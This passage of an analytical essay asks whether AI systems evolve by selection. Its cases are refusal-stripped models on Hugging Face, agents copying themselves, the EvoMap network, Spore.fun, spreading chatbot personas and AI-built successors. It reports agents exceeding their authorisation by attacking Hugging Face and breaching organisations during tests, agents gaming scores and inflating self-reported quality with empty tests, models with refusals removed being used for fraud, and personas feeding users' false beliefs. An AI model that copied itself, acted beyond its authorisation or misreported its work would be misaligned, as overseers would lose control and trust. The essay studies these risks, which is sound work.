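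According to 10a Labs, deleting an altered model does little to remove it from circulation because copies remain in other accounts and on other sites. Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed versions. One of them later disappeared from Hugging Face with its 936 versions, though 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere. But Laufer and colleagues note that compressed models are much less likely than fine-tuned ones to have descendants, so most compressed versions probably keep a variant available without contributing to later generations.

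People make the decisions throughout. At least 1,055 producers altered models, and 61% of them published only one. The busiest of the three large accounts takes requests from the public. Boudry would call this breeding without central control, and the description fits. However, nobody can recall the published models these producers start from, and those models are fairly advanced. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published models trail the best unpublished ones by less than a year.

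Removing a model's refusals takes away part of its gentle design, but it doesn't make the model hostile. In one respect the model becomes more docile, because it now does whatever its user asks, and any aggression comes from the user. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend such models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, a group that covers purposes such as fraud and hacking. This finding supports Boudry and Friederich's warning that a domesticated system need not be safe.

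### Agents that copy themselves

In evaluations in 2025 and 2026, some AI agents copied themselves to other computers. But copying alone does not create heritable variation. A thousand exact copies of an agent that steals could steal a great deal, but none would be more inclined to steal than the original.

The notes that agents give their copies could carry heritable differences, but a test that ends once the first copy is running can't show whether they do. Testers would have to follow several generations and compare the later agents' behavior with the first agent's.

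The best-known incidents of 2026 in which agents acted without authorisation came from training and testing, not from reproduction under selection. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

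### Instructions that agents share

On a network called EvoMap, agents share instructions without needing approval for each exchange. In the network's terms, a "gene" is general guidance for one type of task, and a "capsule" is a particular solution written under that guidance. An agent with a task looks for a suitable capsule, and if it finds none, it writes its own and may publish it. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports data from February and March 2026 on 128,054 agents and nearly 1.6 million genes and capsules.

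Despite the biological terms, the network showed little evolution. Agents reused only 2% of the material that others published. Agents earn credits when the network accepts what they publish, even if no other agent uses it, so many publish in bulk.

The network also ranks what it holds, with a score built from four parts:

score = 0.35 × claimed quality + 0.30 × use + 0.20 × votes + 0.15 × freshness

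Agents state the quality of the items they publish, and the network doesn't check these claims. An item's score for use could correct an exaggerated claim, but 99% of items score below 0.1 for use, so the claims dominate the ranking. Agents must also supply tests of their own work, but in more than 84% of the items that the network approved, those tests checked nothing of substance.

Timing also seems to have mattered. When several items covered the same topic, the ones other agents used were nearly always among the oldest, though Ye and colleagues caution that older items had more time to attract users. Still, if an item succeeds because it came first or because its author overstated its quality, selection will do little to improve the solutions and may instead favour agents that exaggerate, which would be selfish in Hendrycks's broad sense.

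Descent is even harder to establish. EvoMap is supposed to record each time an agent creates or modifies a capsule, with a link to the parent gene. Ye and colleagues found 95 such records for 792,481 capsules, or about one for every 8,300. More descent may have occurred than was recorded, but nobody could reconstruct it from these records.

### Spore.fun

A project called Spore.fun let whole agents reproduce and die. Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala Network, which provides secure computing for software agents, launched it in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for several months and interviewed its developers for *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and paid for its computing with the proceeds. An agent could have offspring once its token reached a total value of $500,000. If the token didn't reach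 that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to delete itself.

The first agent had two offspring, and the next three generations produced six, four and one. The average number of offspring per agent therefore rose from 2 to 3, then fell to 0.67 and 0.25. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running.

Each offspring received a copy of its parent's template, which held settings such as how often to post. The design called for small random changes to this template. All the agents ran on the same language model, so selection had no differences in weights to act on.

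The most striking difference Hu and Rong describe arose between two siblings, Adam and Eve, who began with identical code and then had different conversations on X. Within a few weeks, Adam was posting that his offspring should have no features for human interaction, while Eve welcomed people's suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' separate memories and the randomness of the language model. Such a difference can evolve only if offspring inherit it, and the reproduction procedure copied the template, not the memories. Tong later set out different rules for Adam's and Eve's descendants, which would have made the split heritable, but only because a person decided it.

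Most of the hostility that Hu and Rong report came from outside the population. Traders and automated programs bought up new tokens as soon as they launched, which wiped out the first generation of launches. Later launches survived better because the developers rewrote the procedure twice. The agents did not evolve this defence, although Hu and Rong compare the process to an arms race between predators and prey. Internet users also taught an agent to repeat an insult by repeatedly sending it the same phrase until it filled the agent's memory. If offspring had inherited memories, they could have inherited the insult.

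People influenced nearly every step of Spore.fun, although its stated principle was that only AI should create AI. Human traders' enthusiasm largely determined which tokens reached the target. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that people who held a parent's token voted on the characteristics of its offspring. The developers could shut down any agent, and X could suspend its account. Spore.fun was therefore closer to breeding by a crowd than to evolution in the wild. With only 14 agents in all, luck would probably have outweighed any inherited advantage.

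### Personas that users spread

Users can also copy a chatbot's character without copying its weights. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes a wave of chatbot personas that claimed to be self-aware and produced long, mystical texts about spirals. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Some also posted "spores", longer records from which a particular persona could be restored. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, and they produced the kind of persona she was looking for about half the time.

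Most of her cases started with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The cases became common in April 2025 and declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew the model. Users protested, and OpenAI restored it within days. Eiben and colleagues had worried that people might refuse to switch off robots they were fond of, and something similar seems to have happened with software.

Lopez considers most of these personas parasitic because they reinforced users' false beliefs and the users then helped them spread. She also found harmless cases and a few that helped people.

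Her evidence that the personas descend from one another is weak. She searched Reddit by hand and read hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, but she didn't draw a sample or count how often people copied each seed, so it is impossible to tell which seeds spread best or whether the more harmful ones had an advantage. She also thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, because some users were upset to find strangers publishing insights the users had thought were their own. If the same model gives many people the same ideas, the personas will resemble each other even without copying.

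Researchers could test for descent by looking for arbitrary details, such as a misspelling, that recur in later seeds. Scholars use shared mistakes in the same way to work out which manuscript a scribe copied from.

A commenter on the post rejects the comparison with parasites. The commenter argues that people who believe a chatbot is conscious and in trouble have an ordinary reason to spread its words, and that treating them as hosts ignores that reason. Another reader replied that versions claiming to be conscious will spread better whether or not the claim is true. The two points are compatible, because people's beliefs can determine which versions spread. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, notes that talk of parasites has mostly been descriptive so far and asks what the comparison would predict.

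A person makes every copy here, as with published models. But the text can influence that person's judgement, much as a chain letter does, so human choice offers less protection. Many of the texts are meant to end up in the training data of future models, where they could affect systems whose users never saw a seed. Lopez recommends that AI companies filter them out.

### Successors that AI helps to build

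AI companies decide which successor models to train, but their existing models now do much of the development work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, so it is partly a self-assessment.

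A model might lead a piece of research, planning and running the experiment, while people decide whether to use the result and so what is copied. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI makes research more efficient but people keep control of its direction. If so, people are still the breeders, though they may be checking what they select less closely. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* says that human review of code has become the company's bottleneck, and The Decoder's headline puts Claude's share of the code at over 90%.

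Suppose reviewers can properly check 100 changes a day, and the model's output rises from 100 changes a day to 1,000. They could leave 900 changes waiting every day, spend a tenth as long on each change, or hand most of the checking to another model. The first is the safest but slowest, so a company with competitors will be tempted to choose one of the others.

Selection may matter more for these small changes than for whole models, because a company trains few successors but may consider thousands of changes to the code and data that produce them. If nobody reads a change carefully, whether it stays depends on automated tests, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. People still choose the tests, but that may not prevent unwanted traits, since the egg company also chose how to measure its hens.

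### Thresholds for evolvability

Regulators who want to know when such systems need special controls could start with the five properties that Rana and Singh propose to assess:

- whether a system can start new instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in a form that later versions inherit;
- whether rewriting, fine-tuning or merging produces new variants;
- whether rewards, popularity, profit or success at evading controls favour some variants;
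- whether it can act on the world through browsers, cloud services, robots or the procedures of an institution.

They would then attach conditions to a system's release. An agent would not be allowed to obtain cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would sign every variant so that they could revoke it. They would also run agents in isolated environments and test in advance whether they could still shut an agent down in unfamiliar situations. Independent logs would record the riskiest actions.

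Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but these conditions are mostly rules that a system either meets or breaks. Regulators could also try to measure two quantities from the mathematics of selection: how many surviving copies each unauthorised copy leaves on average, and how many more copies a harmful variant leaves than a harmless one. None of the work on published models, shared instructions, Spore.fun or personas measured the difference between harmful and harmless variants, so it cannot show whether selection is making AI systems less gentle.

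The proposal also requires developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and merged models. EvoMap's voluntary records are almost empty, and the documentation on Hugging Face, also voluntary, gets thinner with each generation. A legal duty might work better for large companies, but it would be hard to enforce on the thousand or so people who publish models without safety training.

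The table rates each kind of copying on the evidence so far.

| Channel | Copying | Heredity | Variation | Human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published models | Very common | Clear for labels, unmeasured for conduct | Frequent and mostly deliberate | Strong, but spread over many people whom nobody controls |
| Self-copying agents | Achieved in tests | Exact if the agent copies only its files | None among exact copies, possible through notes | Strong in tests, possibly absent after an escape |
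| EvoMap | Rare, with 2% of items reused | Almost unrecorded | Plentiful | Limited, since agents and a formula do most of the choosing |
| Spore.fun | 13 offspring in five generations | Template copied, learned differences not shown to pass on | Random changes by design, with larger differences in memory | Strong, through traders, voters and developers |
| Spreading personas | Common but uncounted | Uncertain, since one model can give many users the same ideas | Likely but unmeasured | Present at every step, but open to persuasion |
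| Successors built with AI | Few per company | Possible through code, data and grading | Deliberate | Strong over training and release, weaker over individual changes |
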